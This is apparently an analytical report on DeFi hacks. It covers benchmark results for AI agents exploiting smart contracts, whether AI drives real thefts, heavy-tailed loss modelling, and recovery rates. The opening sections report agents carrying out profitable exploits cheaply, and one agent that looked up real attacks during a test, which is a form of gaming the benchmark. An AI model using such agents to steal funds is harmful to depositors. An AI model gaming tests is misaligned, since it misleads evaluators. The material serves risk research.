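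Those results may partly reflect memory, since public accounts of old hacks probably appear in the training data. The models were therefore also tested on hacks that took place after their training data ended. Three models together solved 19 of 34 cases, worth at most $4.6 million. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 13 of the 20 it could fairly attempt. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so the dollar total is a less stable measure than the success rate.

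Most contracts that a real attacker searches have no useful flaw. To test models under these conditions, Xiao and colleagues ran two of them on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. One pass with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, which would have left a profit of $218. Halving that cost would have raised the profit about ninefold, to almost $2,000.

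A real attacker exploited one of the flaws four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000. Agents therefore compete with other hackers for the same flaws, so a scan that looks profitable in simulation may come too late to make money.

Newer models do much better. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, ran an updated test in May 2026 on 12 hacks from that year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not generally released, solved all 12 within eight attempts and took a simulated $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues calculate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months across models since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before. But with only 12 contracts, solving one more that holds a lot of money can raise revenue sharply, so the doubling time is weak evidence of how quickly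 skill is improving.

### Why some tests found almost no successes

An AI agent's success at exploiting DeFi protocols depends heavily on what information it can access. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, researchers at the investment firm a16z crypto gave an OpenAI agent 20 past cases of price manipulation. It produced a profitable attack in 10, but the researchers then found that it had looked up the real attacks and used them as a guide. Once they cut off its access to later records, it succeeded in only two.

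When the researchers then gave the agent guidance based on the 20 real attacks, its success rate rose to 70%. Even in the failed cases, the agent identified the flaw correctly. It sometimes gave up because it underestimated the possible profit, and it persisted more when the researchers lowered the profit required for success from $10,000 to $100. Price manipulation is harder than many other attacks, so this test is less informative about simple coding mistakes.

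In EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and two crypto firms, the best AI agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested five agents on 22 hacks that happened after every model's release. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent in a separate detection test identified 65% of the flaws.

That test took place in late February and early March 2026, only about three months before Mythos Preview's perfect score. Better models explain part of the difference, but the conditions also differed. SCONE-bench starts each agent with a million units of the blockchain's own currency and allows eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made agents obtain the tokens they needed for an attack. Real attackers can often borrow large sums for the length of a single transaction, so generous starting funds are more realistic than they seem,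 but arranging the loan adds a step where an agent can fail.

The largest of these tests produced scores between the extremes. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real hacks and used 200 of them to test how well agents could carry out attacks. Agents got full marks for matching the real attacker's profit. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% at $2.39 a case, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 37% at $0.37. These scores probably overstate how well the same agents would do against unfamiliar contracts, because the agents already knew which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had, and many of the hacks were old enough to appear in training data.

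However, these tests all use models from mid-2026 or earlier, and attackers can now use stronger ones. There is fairly strong evidence that AI agents can carry out many smart-contract attacks without expert help, at a cost of a few dollars each when someone has already found the flaw.

### Evidence from real thefts

The fact that AI agents can hack DeFi protocols does not show that thieves are using them. A blockchain records the transactions in an attack but not whether a person or an AI planned them, and TRM's breakdown by attack method has no category for AI.

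The pattern of hacks in 2026 is roughly what cheap AI attacks would produce. TRM Labs says that smart-contract exploits, the kind of attack these benchmarks test, account for 125 of its 207 cases and most of the increase. CertiK finds that a growing share of attacks on code target contracts more than a year old. Old contracts that hold little money may not be worth several days of a specialist's time, but they are worth examining when AI can do it for about a dollar each.

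zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, makes this argument directly. It expects small projects to become attractive targets because an attacker can afford many failures for each success. The timing fits too, since the firm dates the improvement in AI tools to late 2025, shortly before the counts rose. But zkSecurity sells AI-assisted audits, and a good match in timing would also appear if something else had changed in early 2026.

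TRM's simpler explanation is that there are now more protocols, tokens and contracts to attack. Steady growth in targets alone would not easily explain why the count more than doubled in a year, but growth combined with better monitoring might.

One proposed sign of AI use is theft from contracts whose source code is not public. Attackers must work from the bytecode, the machine-readable form of the program, which people are slow to interpret. An article published by the crypto exchange LCX cites the analytics company Chainalysis's figure of $36.7 million for such thefts and warns that attackers are using language models to read bytecode at scale.

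This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Huang and colleagues collected 541 hacks dating back to 2020, and 116 of them involved contracts without public source code, so people were probably attacking such contracts before AI could help much. The amount is also small, at less than 4% of TRM's total even if all $36.7 million was lost in the first half of 2026.

Attackers may not have needed AI for the largest DeFi thefts of early 2026. According to Immunefi, the theft from Drift followed six months of social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). In TRM's data, stolen keys and similar failures caused about 76% of losses but only 15% of incidents. In CertiK's data, the 204 attacks on code caused $151.6 million in losses, or 12% of the half-year's total, so AI would have caused only a small part of the losses even if it had carried out all of these attacks.

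That ceiling covers only attacks on code. AI can also write messages and imitate people on video calls, which may help attackers with the deception behind larger thefts. The security firm Blockaid expects AI-related exploits to increase, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026).

AI has probably contributed to the rise in the number of hacks, especially small attacks on old code, but how much of the rise it caused is unknown. There is little sign so far that it has increased the total amount stolen.

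### What an unstable rate means for forecasts

AI also helps defenders, so better models won't necessarily keep raising the rate of hacks. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, all or nearly all of the agents spotted the flaw in six of the 22 recent hacks (27%). A cheap scan before launch might have prevented those six.

Repairing a contract that is already running is harder. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench were designed to let their owners replace the code. Huang and colleagues tested repairs on 94 of these. The GPT-5.5 agent blocked the original attack in 47.9% of them, but it blocked the attack and kept the contract working for legitimate users in only 23.4%.

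This difference between old and new contracts could produce a temporary wave of hacks. The rate would rise as attackers exploited flaws in older contracts. It would later fall as those contracts were emptied by hackers or by users withdrawing their money, since newer contracts would have fewer mistakes. No one has tested this prediction, and it would be wrong if new AI models kept finding kinds of flaws that earlier scans had missed.

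Companies can usually update or switch off an AI agent, so there may be fewer unrepairable agents than unrepairable DeFi protocols. But updates can introduce new mistakes, and attackers can study the same models that companies use. DeFi therefore gives little reason to assume that losses per agent will hold steady from year to year.

Recent counts deserve more weight than a six-year average, but even last year's figures can mislead. TRM counted 83 hacks and $2.3 billion in losses in the first half of 2025. As a forecast for the first half of 2026, that hack count would have been too low by a factor of 2.5, and the loss figure too high by a factor of 2.4.

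## How large do DeFi losses get?

The mean loss in Bundi's dataset is $8.79 million, but the median is only $0.50 million. With about 170 events a year, DeFi has lost an average of about $1.5 billion a year, whereas multiplying the number of events by the median would give only $85 million. Most of the money is lost in a small number of very large thefts, so a forecast of total losses depends mainly on how often those happen and how big they can get.

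### A few thefts take most of the money

Half of Bundi's 1,075 events cost $0.50 million or less each. Together, these smaller events cost at most about $269 million, which is under 3% of the total for all events. The Ronin theft alone cost more than twice as much as the smaller events combined.

Losses are even more concentrated in Beyer's list of 218 hacks, where the largest eight account for 50.6% of the total and the largest twenty for 71.4%. Part of this concentration comes from centralized exchanges, with Bybit alone making up 18.4% of losses. Immunefi counts exchange losses separately from DeFi losses, on the grounds that Bybit's failure was in its own custody and approval process. Excluding Bybit, the next seven hacks make up about 39% of the remaining losses, and two of them, at DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, were also exchange hacks.

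Means are just as misleading within a single type of attack. Beyer finds that the mean loss is about 19 times the median for phishing and about 42 times the median for bridge exploits. But the bridge figure is based on only four incidents, and one theft of $586 million seems to account for nearly all of the losses. The ratio is about 5 for stolen private keys, based on 45 incidents.

Elem and Talmon find a similar pattern in their 601 technical exploits, where fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. On a web page from the same project, *Legitimate Overrides*, the ten largest incidents account for 40% of losses and the top 1.4% of cases account for 80%. These two figures cannot describe the same set of cases. The 80% figure fits the full set of 705, where the ten systemic collapses make up 1.4% of cases and 78% of losses. The 40% figure is more useful for forecasting hacks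 because it probably covers only the exploits.

### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Concentration figures describe past losses. To estimate the chance of a loss larger than any on record, a forecaster also needs a model of the tail of the loss distribution.

Bundi uses a standard method called peaks over threshold. It sets a high threshold, ignores every loss below it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it. A mathematical theorem justifies this. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold roughly follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller losses look like. That suits DeFi, where small thefts often go unrecorded. The formula is:

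P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ × y / β)^(−1/ξ)

- y is an amount in dollars above the threshold.
- P(excess > y) is the probability that a loss which has passed the threshold exceeds it by more than y.
- β is the scale, also in dollars. Doubling β doubles every excess.
- ξ is the tail index, which controls how slowly the probability falls as y grows.

When ξ is 0, the formula reduces to the exponential e^(−y/β), and very large losses are extremely rare. When ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and some averages are infinite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, state that the mean is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the variance only if ξ is below 1/2.

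If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few losses remain. Bundi tries nine thresholds in each sector, from the median to the 90th percentile, and uses the highest at which ξ stays fairly stable. At least 20 losses, and at least a tenth of the sector's losses by count, must lie above it. Here, "tail events" means the losses above the threshold.

| Sector | Tail events | ξ | 95% interval for ξ | β ($ million) | 1-in-100 excess ($ million) |
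|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 20 | 1.87 | 0.58 to 3.18 | 17.6 | 51,700 |
| Other | 24 | 1.58 | 0.54 to 2.63 | 0.2 | 180 |
| Derivatives | 25 | 1.45 | 0.42 to 2.38 | 3.7 | 2,000 |
| Lending | 21 | 0.75 | −0.28 to 1.50 | 24.8 | 1,010 |
| Decentralized exchanges | 51 | 0.72 | 0.18 to 1.15 | 7.1 | 260 |
| Stablecoins | 21 | 0.65 | −0.39 to 1.33 | 13.2 | 380 |
| Yield products | 23 | 0.61 | −0.22 to 1.24 | 11.5 | 290 |

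The last column is calculated from Bundi's ξ and β. It gives the excess that one tail event in a hundred would surpass.

Four sectors have a ξ between 0.61 and 0.75, no higher than published estimates for banks. The remaining three have a ξ above 1, which means their fitted distributions have no finite mean. But a high ξ does not always mean large losses. The "other" sector has the second-highest ξ, yet its β is so small that its 1-in-100 excess is the lowest of the seven.

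A model of DeFi losses can have an infinite mean even though the sector holds a finite amount of money. In practice, this means that the average of past losses never settles, because sooner or later a new record loss is large enough to pull it up again. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) raised this problem for banks, which were using the same kind of model to decide how much capital to hold. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of later work, explains that the usual reasoning about diversification also fails. An insurer normally reduces its risk by covering many clients, but this helps little if one client's loss can exceed the premiums from all the others.

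### Lending and bridges compared

Rearranging the formula gives the excess that one tail event in N would surpass:

y = (β / ξ) × (N^ξ − 1)

With N = 100, this is (24.8 / 0.75) × (100^0.75 − 1) for lending, or about $1.0 billion. For bridges, it is (17.6 / 1.87) × (100^1.87 − 1), or about $52 billion.

| Surpassed by one tail event in | Lending | Bridges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $23 million | $25 million |
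| 10 | $153 million | $688 million |
| 100 | $1.0 billion | $52 billion |
| 1,000 | $5.8 billion | $3.8 trillion |

The median excess is almost the same in both sectors, and the whole difference comes from the rarer losses. Each sector has a little over three tail events a year, so a 1-in-100 tail event should occur about once in 30 years. For bridges, the fitted model therefore predicts a single theft of more than $52 billion about that often, which exceeds the $49.1 billion that all bridges together hold.

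The tail of the bridge curve also seems too heavy for the data it was fitted to. If the curve were right, the largest of 20 tail events would typically exceed the threshold by about $5.2 billion, and there would be only about a 10% chance that all 20 were no larger than the actual maximum, the $624 million Ronin loss. Bundi notes the same problem in all three sectors with ξ above 1, where the fitted curve rises faster than the data for the largest losses.

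### Why the exposure cap decides the answer

Bundi simulates 200,000 years for each sector to turn these curves into annual losses. Each simulated year has a random number of loss events, each of random size. Losses below the threshold come from the record, and those above it from the fitted curve. The 99.9% annual loss is the total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeds. Banking regulators once used the same standard to set capital requirements for this kind of risk.

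Bundi also caps every simulated loss at the holdings of the sector's largest protocol, because a single event cannot take more than a protocol holds.

| Sector | 99.9% annual loss with cap ($ billion) | With cap (% of TVL) | Without cap (% of TVL) | Middle half of refitted estimates, with cap (% of TVL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 16.0 | 32.5 | 67,326 | 25.5 to 40.8 |
| Other | 5.0 | 27.5 | 286 | 4.8 to 27.7 |
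| Derivatives | 15.0 | 22.8 | 638 | 21.8 to 27.1 |
| Lending | 12.0 | 18.0 | 22.3 | 3.2 to 18.9 |
| Stablecoins | 4.3 | 16.1 | About 16 | 3.1 to 30.1 |
| Yield products | 1.7 | 15.3 | About 30 | 5.5 to 17.3 |
| Decentralized exchanges | 2.0 | 14.1 | 46.2 | 10.5 to 15.9 |

Without the cap, the annual loss for bridges at the 99.9% level is about $33 trillion, or 673 times the total value they hold. Stablecoins are the only category where the cap makes no difference.

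When the tail is heavy, most of the loss in a very bad year usually comes from one event. Lending has about 3.3 tail events a year, so its 1-in-1,000 year corresponds roughly to a 1-in-3,300 tail event. The formula gives a loss of about $14.5 billion for that event, or 22% of lending TVL, which is close to Bundi's uncapped result. With the cap, the 99.9% loss falls to $12.0 billion, slightly more than the $11.85 billion held by Aave V3, the largest lending protocol. The capped figure therefore largely reflects the size of Aave V3, and it would change if Aave V3 grew or shrank, even without any new hacks.

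The bridge figure probably represents two complete wipeouts in one year. Under the fitted curve, two losses of even $16 billion would occur in the same year more often than once in a thousand years. The 99.9% loss must then be at least twice the cap, so the cap was no more than about $8 billion. On the same curve, a bridge would suffer an $8 billion loss about once in 12 years. Six years without one are too few to rule out that rate, but no recorded bridge loss comes close to that size.

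The cap affects the expected loss as well as the loss in an extreme year. With a cap of $8 billion, the average excess in the bridge tail would be about $450 million. The 20 actual tail events averaged at most $162 million, since all 61 bridge losses together came to $3.24 billion. Most of the modelled average therefore comes from thefts larger than any that have happened. Doubling the cap would raise the average excess by about 40% for bridges but only about 3% for lending, because lending's ξ of 0.75 makes very large losses much rarer.

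Some limit is necessary. Taleb and Cirillo show that losses with a very high upper limit can look as if they have an infinite mean because no loss has yet come near the limit. They recommend a smooth adjustment, in which the probability of a loss falls to zero as its size approaches the limit, instead of a hard cap, which treats every larger loss as equal to the limit. For bridges, with a limit of $8 billion, their formula gives an average excess of about $390 million, compared with $450 million under a hard cap, so the choice of method matters less than the choice of limit.

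Bundi's cap also allows unrealistically large thefts. In the sector simulation, a theft from a small bridge can take as much as the largest bridge holds. The largest protocol can also lose everything, which may be rare. Li and colleagues modelled the share of TVL lost in 540 incidents. Many protocols lost everything, but larger ones did so less often, and the model predicted that eight major protocols would lose only 4% to 13% of their holdings per incident.

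That evidence is weaker than it appears. Li and colleagues had no usable TVL for 359 of the 540 incidents and assumed a total loss in each. If the protocols in those incidents were mostly small, this assumption alone would make small protocols look more likely to suffer a total loss. Even so, the 99.9% figures depend on the extreme assumption that the largest protocol in a sector loses everything.

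Capital needs look even larger for a single protocol, which cannot spread its risk across a sector. Bundi's 99.9% annual loss for the ten largest lending services ranges from 34% of TVL at Aave V3 to 81% at Euler V2. For Aave V3 that is $4.0 billion, about 50 times its expected annual loss of $80 million. Aave's $360 million reserve would cover the expected loss more than four times over, but only 9% of the 99.9% loss. These estimates rely on the doubtful assumption that a protocol's number of loss events is proportional to its size.

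### Testing the fits

Each of the seven curves is fitted to between 20 and 51 tail events. Bundi refits each curve to 1,000 random resamples of the data to get 95% intervals for ξ. All seven intervals include 1, so the data cannot show, for any sector, whether the mean is finite. The intervals for lending and bridges also overlap, between 0.58 and 1.50, so chance may explain some of the large gap between their 1-in-1,000 losses.

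More data would help only slowly. The standard error of ξ is approximately (1 + ξ) / √n, where n is the number of tail events. If the true ξ for lending is 0.75, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 would take about 190 tail events. Lending has 21 and gains about three a year, so this would take roughly another 50 years. For bridges, whose ξ is further from 1, about 42 tail events would be enough, which would take some seven more years at the past rate. Both calculations assume that the underlying risk stays the same, which is unlikely.

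A single event can also change the estimate substantially. When Bundi removes the largest loss in a sector, ξ changes by 0.16 to 0.5. In lending, it falls from 0.75 to 0.35, which would make the variance finite instead of infinite. With β unchanged, the 1-in-100 excess would fall from about $1.0 billion to about $280 million, although refitting would probably also raise β and offset part of the drop.

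Bundi reports that every sector stays on the same side of the infinite-mean boundary when up to the largest 0.5% of its events are removed. This is a mild test, because 0.5% of the 61 bridge losses is less than one event, and even in the largest sector it is fewer than two.

Other curves fit equally well. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A lognormal can produce very large losses, but its mean is always finite. Bundi compares the two with a Vuong test, which checks whether one model fits significantly better than another, and finds no significant difference in any of the seven sectors, though the lognormal fits slightly better in six. Bundi keeps the generalized Pareto, which is reasonable for comparison with banks, but the infinite means in three sectors depend on that choice.

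Such ties are normal with small samples. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated artificial data from a lognormal, an exponential and a power law, whose tail has the same shape as a generalized Pareto with positive ξ. With 100 observations or fewer, their test could not rule out a power law for any of the three. Ties can also occur in larger samples. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds a similar tie between a lognormal and a power law with an upper limit for the sizes of data breaches caused by hacking.

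Estimating losses at the 99.9% level requires even more data. Lending has about 33 loss events a year, so the loss that defines its 1-in-1,000 year is roughly a 1-in-33,000 event, and the record contains only 207 events. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) examines a related measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. It concludes that with N observations from a power-law type of model, analysts cannot generally claim to estimate expected shortfall for probabilities much below 1/N. By that standard, the record is too short for the lending estimate, which involves a probability more than a hundred times smaller than 1/207.

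The lending loss falls from 18% of TVL to 7% at the less extreme 99.5% level (the worst year in 200), and to 5% at 99%. Most of the refitted estimates for lending are also below 18%, with the middle half between 3.2% and 18.9%.

These ranges are narrower for bridges and derivatives than for lending because of the assumed cap, so they are little evidence that the risk in those sectors is better understood. The middle half of the derivatives estimates lies between 21.8% and 27.1%, even though the sector's ξ could be anything from 0.42 to 2.38. Whenever the refitted tail is heavy enough, the worst year is the loss of the largest protocol, and further changes to ξ hardly affect the result.

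### Does an α of 1.33 confirm a power law?

Elem and Talmon report that losses from exploits follow a power law with an exponent α of about 1.33, which seems to be independent support for a heavy tail. They present a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.150 and a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation. Both the exponent and the p-value are harder to interpret than this suggests.

An exponent can describe a power law in two ways. The density exponent describes how quickly the probability of a loss of about size x falls as x grows, while the survival exponent describes how quickly the probability of a loss of x or more falls. As Clauset and colleagues set out, the survival exponent is always lower by exactly 1. The tail index ξ is 1 divided by the survival exponent, so the two readings of 1.33 have very different consequences:

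| If 1.33 is the | Survival exponent | ξ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival exponent | 1.33 | 0.75 | Finite | Infinite |
| Density exponent | 0.33 | 3.0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Elem and Talmon do not specify in their paper whether 1.33 is a survival exponent or a density exponent. In their slides for the same work, they conclude that losses have a defined mean and an infinite variance, so they treat it as a survival exponent. That would match Bundi's ξ for lending exactly. However, the fitting formula that Clauset and colleagues popularized gives the density exponent. If Elem and Talmon used that formula, they misinterpreted their result in the slides.

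The concentration of losses helps to check the two readings. With a survival exponent of 0.33, the largest loss would on average make up at least two thirds of the total. Ronin, the largest, is only 6.5% of the $9.60 billion lost to exploits, so that reading cannot describe the losses well, even if the software produced that number. With a survival exponent of 1.33, the largest 50 of 601 losses would account for about 54% of the total, compared with the 80% that Elem and Talmon report, so neither reading describes the whole dataset well.

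The p-value supports the same conclusion. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, so 0.150 means the two differ by up to 15 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the losses followed the fitted power law. A low p-value is therefore evidence against the power law, whereas in most experiments researchers hope for a low p-value because they want to reject the hypothesis they are testing. Clauset and colleagues warn readers about this difference, and they reject a power law when p is 0.1 or less.

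If Elem and Talmon ran the standard test, a p-value below 0.001 is strong evidence that a power law does not fit the losses they used. Their main practical point, that emergency powers are most useful against rare, very large thefts, still holds because the concentration of losses is visible in the data without fitting a curve. But α is not a sound basis for forecasting how large such thefts could become, and its apparent match with Bundi's lending estimate is not further evidence.

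### What a forecast can safely use

A few events account for most of the total losses, and the mean loss is far above the median. This concentration is the most secure finding, since three datasets with different rules all show it. Several quiet years are therefore weak evidence of low risk, and the average from a short record is likely to be too low if the record contains no very large theft.

Bridges have also had unusually large losses, whatever their true ξ. Their median loss was $2.90 million, the highest of any sector and almost six times the median for DeFi as a whole, probably because bridges hold large pools of locked tokens.

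The exact shape of the tail is much less certain. The record does not establish that any sector has an infinite mean loss, or that bridges have a heavier tail than lending. The 99.9% annual losses are best treated as scenarios in which a sector's largest protocol loses everything. These scenarios are useful, but six years of data provide little support for the claim that such losses occur one year in a thousand.

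For agents, the limit on each loss is therefore likely to matter more than any value of ξ taken from DeFi. A spending cap sets that limit for payments, however heavy the tail. Where an agent has no cap, a forecaster would have to guess the limit. If the tail were as heavy as estimated for bridges, doubling that guess could raise the expected loss by about 40%.

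## How much stolen money comes back?

Most DeFi loss figures include money that victims later got back. Across crypto, recent estimates of the share of stolen value recovered range from about 5% to 16%, and fewer than one theft in ten leads to any recovery.

Victims can get money back in four ways:

- Negotiated return: the thief sends money back, usually keeping a share as a "bounty".
- Freeze: a token's issuer or the operators of a blockchain block the thief's account, and may then move the money back to its owners.
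- Police seizure: the authorities take the money from the thief and return it, often years later.
- Compensation: the protocol or one of its backers pays victims from its own money.

Compensation moves the loss from depositors to whoever pays them, but doesn't reduce the total. Published accounts often don't distinguish compensation from recovery. Helius, a company that provides services for the Solana blockchain, says that the Wormhole bridge and the lending service Loopscale both "fully mitigated losses". Loopscale recovered $5.8 million, but Wormhole's users received $326 million in reimbursement while the thief still held the stolen tokens.

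Police seizures can be large but slow. In 2022 the US Justice Department seized bitcoin worth about $3.6 billion that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. All the stolen bitcoin was worth only about $71 million at the time of the theft, so a recovery rate in dollars can exceed 100% when prices rise. Sanctions are less useful to victims. *SoK* (2024), a survey of bridge designs, notes that they may stop a thief from spending stolen funds but return no money to the bridge.

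### Recovery rates by count and by value

| Source | Period | Recovered or frozen ($ million) | Lost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De.Fi | 2024 | 129 | 1,457 | 8.8% |
| PeckShield | 2024 | 489 | About 3,010 | 16% |
| PeckShield | 2025 | 335 | 4,040 | 8.3% |
| SlowMist | 2025 | 387 | About 2,930 | 13.2% |
| CertiK | First half of 2026 | 115 | 1,316 | 8.8% |
| Global Ledger | First half of 2026 | About 143 | 1,320 | 10.9% |

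These figures cover all of crypto, not just DeFi. The PeckShield figures come from TodayOnChain and include scams. The SlowMist figures come from Crowdfund Insider's *Cyberattacks and Sophisticated Online Threats Examined in Blockchain Security Report* (2026).

Only Global Ledger, a blockchain analytics company, also gives recovery rates by number of incidents. In its report *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) find that victims recovered money in 16 of 224 incidents (7.1%) in the first half of 2026, up from 5 of 119 (4.2%) a year earlier. The share of stolen value recovered rose from 4.6% to 10.9%.

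This improvement may not be real. In the KelpDAO theft of April 2026, a blockchain's emergency council froze $71 million. If Sypalo and Syrotin counted that money, it makes up half of the recovered money they report for 2026, and the recovery rate without it is about 5.5%. Their 2025 figure also looks too low. Operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million after the Cetus theft in May 2025. That alone would be 6.5% of the $2.47 billion that CertiK counts as lost in the first half of 2025.

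Sypalo and Syrotin suggest that faster disclosure helped recovery. The average time from a theft to its public disclosure fell from 37.2 hours in 2025 to 17.7 in 2026. The time from disclosure to the thief's first deposit at an exchange or a mixer, a service that hides where coins came from, rose from 50.8 hours to 75.5. The total time from theft to first deposit changed little, from 88 hours to 93, so the second interval grew mainly because investigators learned of thefts sooner, not because thieves moved money much more slowly.

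### What the $77.1 billion contains

A widely quoted recovery rate for DeFi is 8.4%, or $6.5 billion recovered out of $77.1 billion lost. A BlockEden.xyz post takes both amounts from De.Fi's database, which also counts exchange hacks, phishing and exit scams. The yearly losses listed in the post add up to only $12.8 billion, so they must come from a much narrower count.

The collapse of Terra accounts for more than half of the $77.1 billion, and there was no thief who could return that money. Subtracting $40 billion for Terra raises the recovery rate to about 17.5%. Other large entries may not be thefts either. The headline of De.Fi's *REKT Report* (2025) for April of that year gives losses of $5.9 billion in 10 incidents, with $2.8 million recovered. The largest crypto hack until then took about $1.5 billion, so most of the $5.9 billion was probably a fall in some token's market value.

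An earlier version of the statistic has the same problem. CryptoSlate's *De.Fi REKT list reveals 18% decrease in lost DeFi funds during September* reports about $2.4 billion recovered out of more than $60 billion lost since January 2022, a total that includes Terra. The recovery rate is about 4%, or 12% without Terra.

It is also unclear which recoveries the $6.5 billion includes. Web3 Is Going Great lists $7 billion recovered from the failed exchange FTX alone, so De.Fi must treat that case differently. De.Fi's 2024 recovery rate of 8.8% is more useful because no collapse on the scale of Terra distorts it. It happens to be close to the 8.4% figure.

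### Euler, Cetus, KelpDAO and Drift

| Theft | Taken ($ million) | Returned or frozen | Route | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, March 2023 | 197 | Nearly all | Negotiated return | About three weeks |
| Cetus, May 2025 | About 220 | $162 million (74%) | Freeze, then a vote | Vote held the same month |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | 292 | $71 million (24%) | Freeze | Still frozen in July 2026 |
| Drift, April 2026 | 285 | None reported | Compensation of $127.5 million | Not given |

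About three weeks after the theft from Euler, a lending protocol, Euler announced that the attacker had returned all the recoverable funds. The protocol had no emergency control that could stop the theft in time, and Elem and Talmon attribute the recovery to negotiation under pressure.

Victims often contact attackers through messages attached to blockchain transactions. *Talking Transactions* (2025) finds that attackers replied to 19.6% of messages that proposed a compromise and 15.9% of those that offered a reward, but only 5.3% of threats. The study uses these rates to measure success, but an attacker can reply without returning any money. Victims may also be more likely to negotiate with attackers who already seem willing to talk, which could explain some of the difference in reply rates.

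A successful negotiation can recover most of the money. In early 2026, the thieves who attacked Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance each kept about 10% and returned the rest, according to Sypalo and Syrotin.

The recovery at Cetus, an exchange protocol on the Sui blockchain, depended on the validators who process Sui's transactions. They froze two of the thief's accounts by refusing to handle transactions from them. Holders of 90.9% of the voting stake then approved a software change that moved the frozen money to an account controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm. The validators could not freeze money that had already left Sui, which is probably why about $58 million stayed missing.

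Thieves stole tokens from KelpDAO by forging a message to its bridge. They used those tokens as collateral to borrow others from the lending platform Aave, leaving it with more than $200 million of bad debt, according to Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026). The emergency council of the Arbitrum blockchain then briefly changed a core contract so that it could move $71 million out of the thieves' account. In July that money was still frozen, awaiting a governance decision, and had not been returned.

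The Drift thieves moved assets to other blockchains within hours, according to altFINS's *DeFi Hacks 2026* (2026). Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, declined to freeze the stolen USDC without an order from a court or the police. Tether, a rival issuer, put up $127.5 million for Drift's users, which covered 45% of their losses, but none of that money was recovered from the thieves.

### Do emergency powers save money?

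Elem and Talmon find that emergency powers could have helped in 601 technical exploits and that someone used them in 130. The $7.51 billion total for those 130 seems to be the amount at stake rather than the amount saved, because the project's website, the Legitimate Intervention Framework, lists only $2.51 billion as "successfully intervened". If so, emergency powers saved about a third of the money at stake in those 130 cases, or 26% of the $9.60 billion lost across all 601.

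Elem and Talmon examine 52 interventions in more detail:

| Who decides | Cases | Typical response time | Average success | Money protected ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few key holders | 38 | 30 minutes | 38.0% | 0.55 |
| A delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | 0.88 |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | 0.17 |

Voting is the slowest method and has the highest success rate, but this doesn't mean that waiting helps. Votes are often about money that someone has already frozen. In the Cetus case, which scores 73%, validators stopped the thief before the vote decided what to do with the money. Another of the five votes, which scores 100%, didn't involve a theft; it changed a stablecoin service's settings during a market scare.

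The $0.88 billion that councils are said to have protected may also include money they did not recover. Elem and Talmon's list of council actions includes Poly Network, a bridge that lost $611 million in 2021 and got it back because the thief chose to return it. If Poly Network is among the nine council cases, it accounts for more than two thirds of the total.

Within these limits, Elem and Talmon find that faster responses save more money. They measure response time from the first credible alert, not from the theft, so they would not count the six days before anyone noticed the Ronin theft.

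Some attacks take only a single transaction, so a pause can protect only the money that is left. Others last long enough for a quick response to help. The theft of about $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital in October 2024 went on for nearly two hours before Radiant's council had paused the service on every affected blockchain.

Emergency powers do not always work. During the November 2025 attack on Balancer, its team paused some newer pools but could not pause older ones because its power to do so had expired. Operators of the Sonic blockchain froze accounts linked to the same attack within two hours, but 78.5% of the money there was still lost. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief had signed permissions that let another account take the tokens.

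A freeze is also an ordinary transaction, so a thief can pay to have a transfer processed before it. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined freezes on Ethereum of the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, and found that at least 7.3% of the frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of the frozen USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. These are shares of addresses, not of money, and many of the owners had probably moved their coins long before the issuer tried to freeze them.

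### Why an average recovery rate misleads

Victims tend to recover either nearly all of the stolen money or almost none, so few cases are close to the average. For 2025, SlowMist counted $387 million recovered or frozen from 18 incidents with total losses of $1.957 billion, a rate of 19.8%. Those 18 must include the Bybit theft, since all the other incidents that year add up to only about $1.5 billion. Bybit recovered about $43 million, or 3% of its loss, so the recovery rate for the other 17 incidents was roughly 70%.

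A larger share of the money can come back after a mistake than after a theft. Bithumb, for example, got back 99.7% of the $44 billion it gave away by accident. Combining Bithumb's and Bybit's figures gives a recovery rate of about 97%, which would be a poor forecast for the next hack.

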